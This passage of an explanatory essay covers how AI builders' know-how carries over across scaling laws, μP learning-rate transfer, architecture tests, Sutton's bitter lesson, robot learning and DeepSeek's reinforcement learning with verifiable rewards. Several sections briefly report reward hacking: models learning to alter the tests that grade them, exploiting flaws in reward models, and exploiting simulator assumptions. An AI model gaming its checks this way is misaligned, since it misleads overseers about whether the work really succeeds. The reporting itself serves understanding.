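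With k = 1 this is the old formula. The team at Meta fitted both versions to runs that used less compute and predicted the results of runs that used more. For the largest models in the team's own experiments, the new version reduced the average forecasting error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent, but on another group's runs it reduced the error only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. An error of 5 per cent is serious because the old formula puts Chinchilla only 2.4 per cent ahead of Gopher. The gap between the two versions' recommended balances of data and model size also grows with the budget, reaching a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest current runs.

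### The same procedure with other architectures

Researchers have also fitted these curves to models that work quite differently from the 2017 transformer. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) fitted them to xLSTM, a recurrent design whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. They trained models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens, and xLSTM reached a lower error than transformers for the same computation. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a transformer, a purely recurrent network and a hybrid with full attention in every fourth layer, at sizes from 60 to 760 million parameters. The hybrid used both data and computation more efficiently than the transformer. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) applies the fixed-budget method to networks that pass discrete pulses between layers,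 and which parameters to count is again central to the analysis.

The procedure has therefore kept working through changes of architecture that made knowledge of attention variants irrelevant, at least in models far smaller than the leading ones. The constants must be refitted each time, which can be difficult, as results for diffusion language models show. These models start from masked or random text and refine many positions at once, whereas ordinary language models generate one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends making diffusion models smaller than ordinary ones and training them on two to five times as many tokens. According to *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), however, the best size of a diffusion model grows faster as computation increases than that of an ordinary model. Both could be true within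 a limited range of computing budgets, but a builder who extrapolated far enough would get conflicting advice.

Extrapolation is especially risky for estimating how much computation one design saves over another. If error falls as C^−0.050, where C is computation and the exponent is the one Kaplan and colleagues found, cutting the error by a fifth takes 87 times the computation. With an exponent of −0.055, it takes 58 times. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of model only within the range of its measurements, because outside that range a little noise in the exponent would greatly change the estimated compute ratio.

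### Copying settings from a small model to a large one

These forecasts are useful only if the large model trains with good settings. The K2 Team fitted a rule for the learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a way to set up networks so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as they get wider, meaning that each layer works with longer lists of numbers. In ordinary networks the best rate changes with width, and in one of the paper's tests on images it shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192.

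A learning rate that suits a narrow network can change the outputs of a wide one far too much. Each number in a layer's output is a weighted sum of all n entries of the input. The weights are random at first, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel and the sum grows only like √n. Training then changes the weights in directions related to the input, so the effects of these changes mostly add up and their sum grows like n.

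The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this layer by layer. With Adam, a common optimizer, builders divide the learning rate of the inner layers by the factor by which the width grows. If 0.01 is the best learning rate at width 256, the inner layers at width 4,096 use 0.01/16, or about 0.0006. Builders also start the output layer with smaller weights and divide attention scores by the head dimension d instead of √d.

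Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 per cent of the computation used to pretrain the large model. The large model performed better than the published model of that size and comparably to one twice as large, though more precise arithmetic and a different form of attention may have contributed. Some settings did not transfer. For instance, the right amount of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Transfer to deeper networks also failed when normalization came after each block, as in the 2017 transformer.

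Several large laboratories appear to use μP or something similar. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a key μP paper and that Grok-2's configuration files suggest it was trained with μP. But their experiments with Llama-style models show that the reasoning behind μP holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide and narrow networks need updates of about the same size relative to their weights, and μP's lower learning rates would make a wide network's updates too small.

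Weight decay prevents this. After a while, the shrinking of the weights balances their growth from training, and the relative size of each update then depends only on the product of the learning rate η and the strength of the decay λ:

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ ∝ √(ηλ)

Researchers had already noticed that μP worked best with a version of weight decay that in effect multiplies λ by 16 when μP divides η by 16. This keeps the product ηλ constant, so for most of training the weight decay cancels the correction that was supposed to explain μP's success. Like the laser builders in Collins's study, the researchers had a recipe that worked but were mistaken about which part mattered. A successor with a different optimizer or no weight decay might have exposed the mistake.

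Other changes have required new rules. According to *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), transfer works for mixtures of experts if the share of active experts and the number of training tokens stay fixed. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the best learning rate carried over from a model with 5.6 billion parameters to one with 20.7 billion, but it fell slightly with longer training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) corrects for this with a cube-root rule, under which training eight times as long halves the best learning rate. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the learning rate transfers across widths in a simplified network, but in its experiments the best rate seems to fall as layers are added.

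### Gains that depend on scale

Builders also use small experiments to decide whether a new design deserves a large run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how well this works, using inventions made between 2012 and 2023. They measured how much less computation a model needs to reach a given error when it includes an invention. They mainly compared transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters to LSTMs of similar size. LSTMs are recurrent networks that were a standard design for language before the transformer. The team tuned the learning rate and fitted a curve for each family.

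The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an error 3.4 above the lowest possible level, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. The team also built a transformer without four later improvements, to its activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. This older version lagged behind the modern one by about the same factor at every scale they tested. The difference between Adam and an older optimizer didn't seem to depend on scale either.

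On a graph with logarithmic axes, the error above the lowest possible level falls along a roughly straight line as computation increases. An improvement that does not depend on scale shifts the line, so one careful small experiment can measure it. The step from the LSTM to the transformer also made the line steeper, which no experiment at a single size can reveal. A builder who had compared the two only at the higher of two error levels would have underestimated the transformer's advantage at the lower one almost fourfold. Multiplying the gains measured in separate experiments can overestimate the combined advantage. At the higher error, this method would have predicted a factor of 21.7, but the measured figure was 7.9.

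Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their curves to 2023 training budgets and get a factor of 352 for the step from LSTMs to 2020 transformers. This number is much less certain than the other two, because it comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's line. They add that LSTMs may have better settings, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Any new architecture has the same disadvantage when builders compare it with a transformer. It might even do worse in every small test they can afford and still do better at a larger scale.

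### Improvements that failed in new tests

A new design can also look better than it is. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues re-implemented dozens of published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase. They started from a model with 223 million parameters and kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation about the same. They tested each version on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve results. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

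The tests may have understated the benefit of some changes, because the team kept the training settings fixed and a new component may need different ones. But RMSNorm, gated activation functions and mixtures of experts were among the few changes that helped, and builders now use them in models more than a thousand times larger.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much its scores varied by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found only two changes whose improvements chance could not easily explain. One of the two then became unstable in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Training error was sometimes a poor guide to what a model could do. For example, replacing the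 softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the error by only 2.4 per cent but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 percentage points.

However, two of the ideas that did badly in these tests now appear in leading open models. Hyper-connections lowered the scores at 1.2 billion parameters and became unstable at 3 billion, but DeepSeek V4 successfully uses a constrained version of them. Kimi K3's attention over earlier layers closely resembles another idea that did badly. Zhao and colleagues used the same recipe for every change, while the builders of V4 and K3 could adapt the rest of the model to the new part.

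A builder who wants to judge a new architecture therefore needs to train it at several sizes, retune it at each, and compare both the gap between the two designs and how fast each improves. She also has to test abilities directly, since a small difference in error can come with a large loss of ability. This takes far more computation than a single comparison, so laboratories with more computing power have an advantage in recognizing good designs as well as in training them. Their builders' sense of which small experiments to trust is a less certain advantage, because they developed it almost entirely on transformers.

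## Which know-how survives the bitter lesson

Frontier builders often defend their approach with Richard Sutton's bitter lesson, the thesis that computation beats human knowledge of the task. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes that before pursuing an idea, people who work on the leading language models ask whether it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it would improve automatically with added computation. But the thesis could also count against the builders, because much of what they know is human knowledge too.

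### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew four observations from 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run such systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which puts far more computation into search and learning.

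Search means trying many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves, and learning means adjusting a system in response to data or experience. Sutton's examples include chess, where a program using deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, and speech recognition, where statistical methods outperformed methods built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation starts with the exponentially falling cost of computation. Most research projects are too short for this to matter, and with a fixed amount of computation, built-in knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Cheaper computation alone would not favour general methods over built-in knowledge, since a program full of chess knowledge also plays better on a faster computer. The argument therefore depends on the claim that such programs level off. Sutton's reasons are that built-in knowledge complicates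 a system in ways that make general methods harder to apply, and that researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. He accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the lesson would hold after AI systems take over research. Sutton said it was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and might not apply to the next 70.

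The lesson discredits domain knowledge that people build in by hand, such as a linguist's grammar rules. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that people should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover this complexity. Someone still has to know which methods do that and how to supply them with data and computation. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says people do need "fancy algorithms", as long as the algorithms scale with computation.

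Knowledge of such methods can last for decades. In the 1990s Gerry Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon through reinforcement learning. Sutton describes AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, as largely a scaled-up version of the same process with a new kind of search. A researcher who understood TD-Gammon would have had a good start on building a Go program without knowing much about the game.

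### Adding structure and removing it later

Builders cannot always choose the most general method, because it may need more computation than anyone has. In *Stanford CS25*, a 2024 lecture, Hyung Won Chung, then at OpenAI, illustrated this with a set of curves. A method with a lot of built-in structure works well with little computation and then levels off. A method with less structure starts badly but overtakes it as computation grows, and one with even less structure takes longer to become useful. Chung advises adding the structure that current computation requires and removing it when computation grows. He thinks researchers are much better at adding structure, because removing it, unlike a clever addition, usually doesn't lead to a paper.

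Chung's main example is the separate encoder and decoder of the 2017 transformer. Separate parameters for input and output made sense for translating English into German, and they also suited academic test data, which tends to have long inputs and short answers. When Chung's team at Google fine-tuned models on 1,832 such tasks, an encoder-decoder model gained more from three days of work than the decoder-only model on which the team had spent almost all its time. In a chat, each answer becomes part of the next input, so there is little reason to process the two with different parameters. The encoder also let earlier words attend to later ones. Chung recalls that this raised scores on a reading test by about 20 points in 2018, but it made little difference in larger models, and it forces a chatbot to process the whole conversation again at every turn.

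Structure removed from earlier models can return in later ones. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash connects its encoder and decoder in much the same way that Chung suspected would become a bottleneck in very deep networks. Computation was the scarce resource in Chung's analysis, and when memory became scarce too, the old design regained some of its value.

### Testing builders' know-how

The bitter lesson suggests judging know-how by whether it gains or loses value as computation grows. Know-how that saves a fixed 10²¹ operations halves the computation needed for a run of 2 × 10²¹ operations, but saves only 0.05 per cent of a run as large as K2-Horizon's. Know-how that halves the computation needed for every run saves more as runs get larger. Know-how that limits what a model can learn will eventually make a laboratory do worse than an otherwise identical one without it, if both laboratories' budgets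 keep growing.

Skill in parallel training clearly gains value as clusters grow. If a chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 100 chips has a failure about every 18 days, and a cluster of 100,000 has one about every 26 minutes. At that rate, a laboratory that cannot recover quickly will hardly make progress. Knowledge of scaling laws also gains value, because a badly planned run wastes more money as budgets grow, though builders have to keep refitting the constants.

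Only some know-how about hyperparameter tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate, carries over to new models. The best learning rate for one network is of little use for the next, but a method for copying settings from small models to large ones becomes more useful as the large models grow. Sutton wants to make even that method unnecessary. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines a design in which every weight has its own step size, which the system learns as it runs.

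Tokenization is closer to what Sutton criticizes. Builders usually choose the vocabulary before training by counting which strings of characters are common, and training does not change it. This saves a lot of computation. An English token averages about four characters, so a model that read single characters would have about four times as many positions and need about sixteen times as many comparisons in full attention. But the model gets no direct information about how its tokens are spelled. As computation gets cheaper, builders have less reason to accept this drawback, so expertise in vocabularies will probably lose value, though it is hard to say when. K2-Horizon still has a conventional vocabulary.

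Prompts and scaffolding, the instructions and code around a finished model, can lose their value within months. In late 2024, Martin (2025) released a program for web research in which one call to a model divided a report into sections and other calls researched and wrote the sections in parallel. He did not let the models decide when to use tools, because their tool use was unreliable. It improved within months, but his design could not take advantage of the improvement. He rebuilt the program to let agents plan the research but kept the parallel writing, and the reports remained disjointed until he dropped the parallel writing too.

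Some scaffolding should last longer. AI Engineer (2025) distinguishes code that helps an agent use greater intelligence from code that makes up for a temporary weakness, such as early models' trouble producing correctly formatted data. Khattab (2025), in *On Engineering AI Systems that Endure The Bitter Lesson*, recommends separating what an application has to do from how it does it. A precise description of the task can remain useful after many of the prompts written for it have been replaced.

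It is unclear whether skill in data selection will carry over. Builders have gained a lot from cleaning web text. According to Kyle Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, removing repeated passages, cookie notices and similar material reduced one scrape from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. But good text is finite. Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion accessible tokens, about 20 times what the K2 Team used in pretraining. If builders increase data with the square root of computation, a run with 400 times the K2 Team's computation would use all of it. Builders would then rely less on skill in discarding text and more on skill in creating new data.

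Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, regards synthetic data as a bottleneck because human experts have to decide what is worth generating. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital, who interviewed him, asked whether that choice could be based on training error instead. If small training runs can reliably measure which data help, data selection becomes a search problem, and more computation will solve more of it. Otherwise, human judgement remains valuable but does not scale.

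Reward and environment design is also hard to classify. More training makes a model better at exploiting mistakes in its reward. For example, a model rewarded when a program passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests. So skill in specifying success becomes more valuable. But a particular set of exercises, say in accounting, contains a lot of domain knowledge, and a stronger model soon has nothing left to learn from it.

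### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that AI still relied on human ingenuity, which researchers had only moved to other parts of the work. People had designed convolutional networks, then a leading method for labelling images, to recognize an object anywhere in a picture. Learning this from examples would have taken vastly more computation. People also designed the architecture for each new problem and put their knowledge into the labels of the training images. Even so, one network misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

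Some of Brooks's objections have held up poorly. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, have much less built-in knowledge of position than convolutional networks but can match them when trained on enough images. Brooks also expected slower progress in chips to make Sutton's approach impractical, but companies have kept increasing computation by buying more chips. His point about where the human work goes has held up better. A 2026 article on Econlib similarly concludes that human insight has shifted from encoding intelligence to shaping and steering systems that learn. This favours today's builders, who now do that work, but it could shift again.

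Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, points out that all of Sutton's examples have a clear measure of success. A chess program wins or loses, and people can compare a speech recognizer's output with the words actually spoken. In Breunig's experience, most organizations struggle to define their goals, and much of what happens in them never becomes data. More computation does not help a system that has nothing definite to optimize. In such settings, the bitter lesson does not discredit knowledge of how to turn a vague aim into a score that is hard to cheat.

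Breunig also offers the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its rival Leela learned chess from little more than the rules, by playing an enormous number of games. Stockfish's developers adopted Leela's deep learning techniques but used a network hundreds of times smaller, inside their own efficient search. Stockfish has been the strongest program since 2020, and it can run on a phone. This is good evidence that adding computation is not always the best way to improve a system. It is weaker evidence against Sutton, because Stockfish improved when a learned network replaced human rules for judging positions, and it relies on search and learning, the two methods he recommends.

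### Whether builders are the next to lose out

The bitter lesson could also apply to builders' own know-how about scaling, which is human knowledge about how to train and could be displaced by learned methods. Sutton wrote that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us", but at present builders do a lot of that search. He told Patel that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, makes a network solve the problems it has seen but does nothing to favour solutions that also work on new ones. He thinks that when a model generalizes well, it is because researchers tried variations until they found one that did. A system that learned how to generalize would make researchers' skill at finding those variations unnecessary.

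Sutton also believes builders chose the wrong starting point. Language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen if the model acts. A conversation does not tell the model whether its answer was right, and its weights do not change when events differ from what it expected. Adding human text improves the model, as built-in knowledge always does at first, but the supply of text is limited. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to do much better, which would make language models another case of the bitter lesson. By 2026 he was calling them both a positive and a negative example of it, because they made enormous scaling possible and then were held back by the limits of human data.

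Patel asked why builders could not start with a language model and let it learn from experience, since imitation gives the model reasonable first attempts, some of which succeed and give it something to learn from. He noted that language models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that people could start with human knowledge in principle, but in practice this had always turned out badly because they became locked into it. He considered mathematics a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

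Developments since then support part of each position. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) describes incredible progress over the past year in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, but a surprisingly modest effect outside those professions. Language models have evidently been a good foundation for learning in fields where software can check many of the results. They have had less success in fields where it can't, and Sutton's criticism remains serious there.

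Karpathy concedes more to Sutton than Patel does. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he agrees that the leading models lack a single clean algorithm that people could just run with more computation. But he doubts that Go and animals prove the alternative works. Go is a closed game with fixed rules. Animals start with abilities that evolution gave them, according to the blogger thezvi's summary of Karpathy's argument in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. If those abilities account for much of what an animal can do, pretraining on text could play a similar role for a machine.

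The alternative is also unfinished. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as saying that deep learning first needs "fundamentally new ideas". Until someone has those ideas, nobody has better-tested knowledge of how to build a general system than today's builders.

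Patel raised a different possibility, that AIs capable of doing research could become as plentiful as computation. In Sutton's account, human expertise loses out because it grows much more slowly than computation, and millions of AI researchers would change that. Solutions designed for one problem might then be worth the effort again, though AIs would design them instead of human builders.

Attachment to a method can also distort forecasts. When a search-based program beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers who had built human strategy into their programs said that brute force was not a general strategy. Builders who have spent years on language models may similarly underrate a rival method, and Sutton may overrate reinforcement learning after spending decades on it.

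### Robot learning

Robotics laboratories borrowed several things from language models: the transformer, the emphasis on scale and careful data, the division into pretraining and post-training, and the lesson that imitation alone leaves a system unreliable. Vedder argued in 2026 that robot learning, which he describes as rich in science and poor in data, was following the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was pretrained partly on first-person video of people and recordings of human-controlled robots, and according to Vedder it can control robots on basic tasks without examples of those tasks.

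Robotics has no equivalent of the text on the internet. Companies often record training examples by having a person steer a robot through a task such as folding a shirt. Potter explains that this requires a robot and an operator for every hour of data, that operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, and that only a fraction of the recordings seem to be useful. Builders knew from language models that data quality matters, but their experience of applying that principle did not carry over to robotics, where Vedder says everyone is still working out what quality means.

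Reinforcement learning is the other missing part. In Vedder's notation, π(s) → a, a policy π chooses an action a in a state s. When a language model does mathematics, the state is mainly the text so far and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text plus that token, so software can compute it exactly and repeat the exercise thousands of times. When a robot arm drops a syringe, the new state depends on friction and contact, and someone has to pick the syringe up before the arm can try again.

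Simulation avoids this problem for some tasks. Lee reports that the company Figure collected years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours, and that its robot then walked without any adjustment. He adds that the same strategy works less well for many other tasks. Vedder is confident that the winning method will be to reproduce real scenes in a conventional simulator, train there, and return to the real robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) promotes a similar cycle, which the company has an interest in selling. AI can also do some of the preparation. O'Shei's *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (2026) discusses research in which coding agents set up simulations and write the reward functions. O'Shei warns, however, that the robot then learns to exploit the simulator's assumptions instead of coping with real friction and sensor noise.

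A conventional simulator contains physics that people wrote down, so Vedder's plan relies on the kind of knowledge Sutton distrusts. When Huang mentioned self-driving companies that train largely in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to find and fix every important difference between the simulator and the road. He would rather have an agent learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience. By the test of growing computation, a simulator is valuable as long as more computation produces more useful experience, which stops when the simulator's errors limit what the robot can learn. Figure's simulator was accurate enough for walking, but builders' experience with text gives them little basis for judging how soon simulators will be accurate enough for handling ordinary objects.

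## Large-scale reinforcement learning as a test of transfer

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the model's results to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm. These results included a score among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, a school mathematics competition in which every answer is a number. Other laboratories soon trained models in a similar way. The new method kept the transformer but changed what the model learns from, so it is the best recent test of how well builders' knowledge carries over to a new method.

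Scaling curves had helped to prompt the change. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the transformer and worked on o1, described one such curve in *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), a talk for OpenAI's online forum. Models from around the time of GPT-3 solved about 35 per cent of a set of sixth-grade arithmetic problems, and the curve implied that reaching 60 per cent would take hundreds of trillions of parameters and more text than the internet contains. His team therefore looked for a way to make models more powerful without making them larger. Researchers could use the curve to judge the limits of the old method, but not to predict when a better one would arrive. Kaiser says that even a year before his talk, 80 per cent on AIME had felt very hard to reach, yet o1 soon scored 83.

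### How training with verifiable rewards works

OpenAI did not publish its algorithm, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a reasoning model released in January 2025. A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a known answer. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes several complete attempts at the same problem. They differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
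2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the program the model wrote, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training software calculates each attempt's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the other attempts.
4. The optimizer makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.
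5. The updated model writes the attempts for the next round.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, calculates the advantage of attempt i from the rewards r of all G attempts in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail all eight times in 92 per cent of groups, so the method works badly on problems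 far beyond the model's present ability.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its average score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and a required format, but the model learned to check its work and try other approaches.

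### What carried over

Knowledge of pretraining became more valuable. DeepSeek's early experiments used models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and did not improve meaningfully on AIME. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved a lot. A builder who had tried only the two small models could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning did not work. A model's earlier training mattered as well as its size. A 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team had specialized in mathematics reached 22.3 per cent on AIME after DeepSeek trained it, compared with 7.9 per cent for Qwen's own fine-tuned version. Kaiser likewise says that reasoning models, unlike earlier models, cannot start from random weights.

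Much of the engineering know-how remained useful too. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated the model's attempts with existing software for serving models, and split the work among chips with a method from V3's pretraining. The training took about 198 hours on 512 chips. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation for this stage at 3.75 per cent of the amount used in pretraining, so DeepSeek could try the new method at full scale with little additional computation.

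Builders could still measure progress with the usual mathematics and programming tests, and they still had to keep test questions out of the training data. But they had to change how they ran the tests. Builders usually get a repeatable score by having the model always choose its most probable token. With long chains of reasoning, this method caused more repetition, and scores varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next. DeepSeek instead sampled up to 64 answers per question and averaged the results.

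Older post-training methods were also still useful. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. The last stage included reward models, networks that score answers for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 83.3 per cent on a test of following instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6. But after the first round of fine-tuning, the model scored only 59.0 per cent on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9. Further training raised this to 79.8 in R1. Builders already knew how to make a model pleasant to use, but they had to learn how to do it without damaging its reasoning.

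### What builders dropped

DeepSeek tried two established methods without success. The first was the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not just the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge automatically whether a step is correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit errors in the scoring.

The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and pursues the promising ones. AlphaGo had used it to play Go, and *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024), a blog post written by an outsider within a week of o1's release, described it as likely that OpenAI was using it too. A Go player has at most 361 possible moves, whereas a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but the search could then get stuck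 in poor solutions. It also needed a value model, a network that estimates how promising an unfinished solution is, and DeepSeek could not train one well enough to keep the system improving. R1-Zero learned to explore alternatives within its own text, without a separate search program.

DeepSeek also dropped the value model used by PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. This network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory. Value is also hard to estimate partway through a response, because a model that revises its reasoning may later contradict what it has written so far. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning, so a builder who trusted the default would have blamed the algorithm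 for a problem caused by the setting.

Some knowledge about using models also became outdated. Builders had long improved language models' answers by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, but this consistently made R1's answers worse. DeepSeek advised users to describe the problem without examples.

This is one laboratory's experience, and DeepSeek itself cautions that the methods it gave up might still work. It found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers and tree search useful for improving the answers of an already trained model, but it could not make either method worthwhile during large-scale training.

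### What builders had to learn

In its announcement of o1, OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling its approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". One difference is that pretraining uses existing text, and the model can process all the positions in it at once, while in reinforcement learning the model has to generate the training data one token at a time. Some attempts are much longer than others, so many chips may sit idle until the longest one finishes.

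Khatri and colleagues dealt with this by using some chips to generate attempts and others to train the model. The training chips send new weights to the generating chips after every update, even if an attempt is only half finished. This keeps the chips busy, but one attempt may contain text from several versions of the model. The team got the best results when training could run up to eight steps ahead of generation.

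Dividing the work creates a further problem because writers and trainers use different software, and rounding makes them calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The size of each update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a rounding error can affect the update as if the model had changed. If the trainer's probability were 0.01 per cent higher at every token, its probability for a whole attempt of 12,000 tokens would be 3.3 times the writer's. Builders at MiniMax found that the mismatch was especially large in the network's last layer and fixed it by using more precise arithmetic there. Builders had no reason to look for such an error in pretraining, which does not involve a separate program that writes the data.

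Builders also needed problems with reliable checks. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that do not publish their test cases. It used an earlier model to write programs that generated tests. DeepSeek then removed tests that known correct solutions failed and selected tests that caught known incorrect ones. Tests for ordinary software engineering took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on those tasks. On a standard software engineering test, V3 solved 42.0 per cent of the problems and R1 solved 49.2 per cent, a much smaller gain than in mathematics.

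Models can learn to exploit a reward even when it is easy to calculate. When DeepSeek trained a model against its reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. It also left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because proofs are hard to check. Kaiser considers the need for verifiable data the main remaining obstacle, since some judgments, such as whether a joke is funny, have no answer to look up.

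### Fitting curves to reinforcement learning

The habit of forecasting large runs from cheaper ones carried over, but the pretraining formula did not. Khatri and colleagues studied how the share of problems a model solves, its pass rate, rises during reinforcement learning. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted more reliably than the power laws of pretraining:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

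R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the computation used so far, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Two invented recipes show why builders should estimate the ceiling as well as the speed. Both start at a pass rate of 0.30 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway there from its starting rate after 500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). The second has a ceiling of 0.60 and takes 2,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first has the higher pass rate, 0.43 against 0.40. After 8,000, the second is ahead, 0.54 against 0.49. A builder who stopped both runs at 1,000 GPU-hours and chose the leader would get the recipe that does worse at 8,000.

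The team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the study, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. It tested one design choice after another and found these effects:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer formulas for the update | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower start, higher ceiling |
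| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens, up from 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Sending new weights to the writers continuously | Faster, with a similar ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |
| More attempts per problem but fewer problems | Almost no difference |

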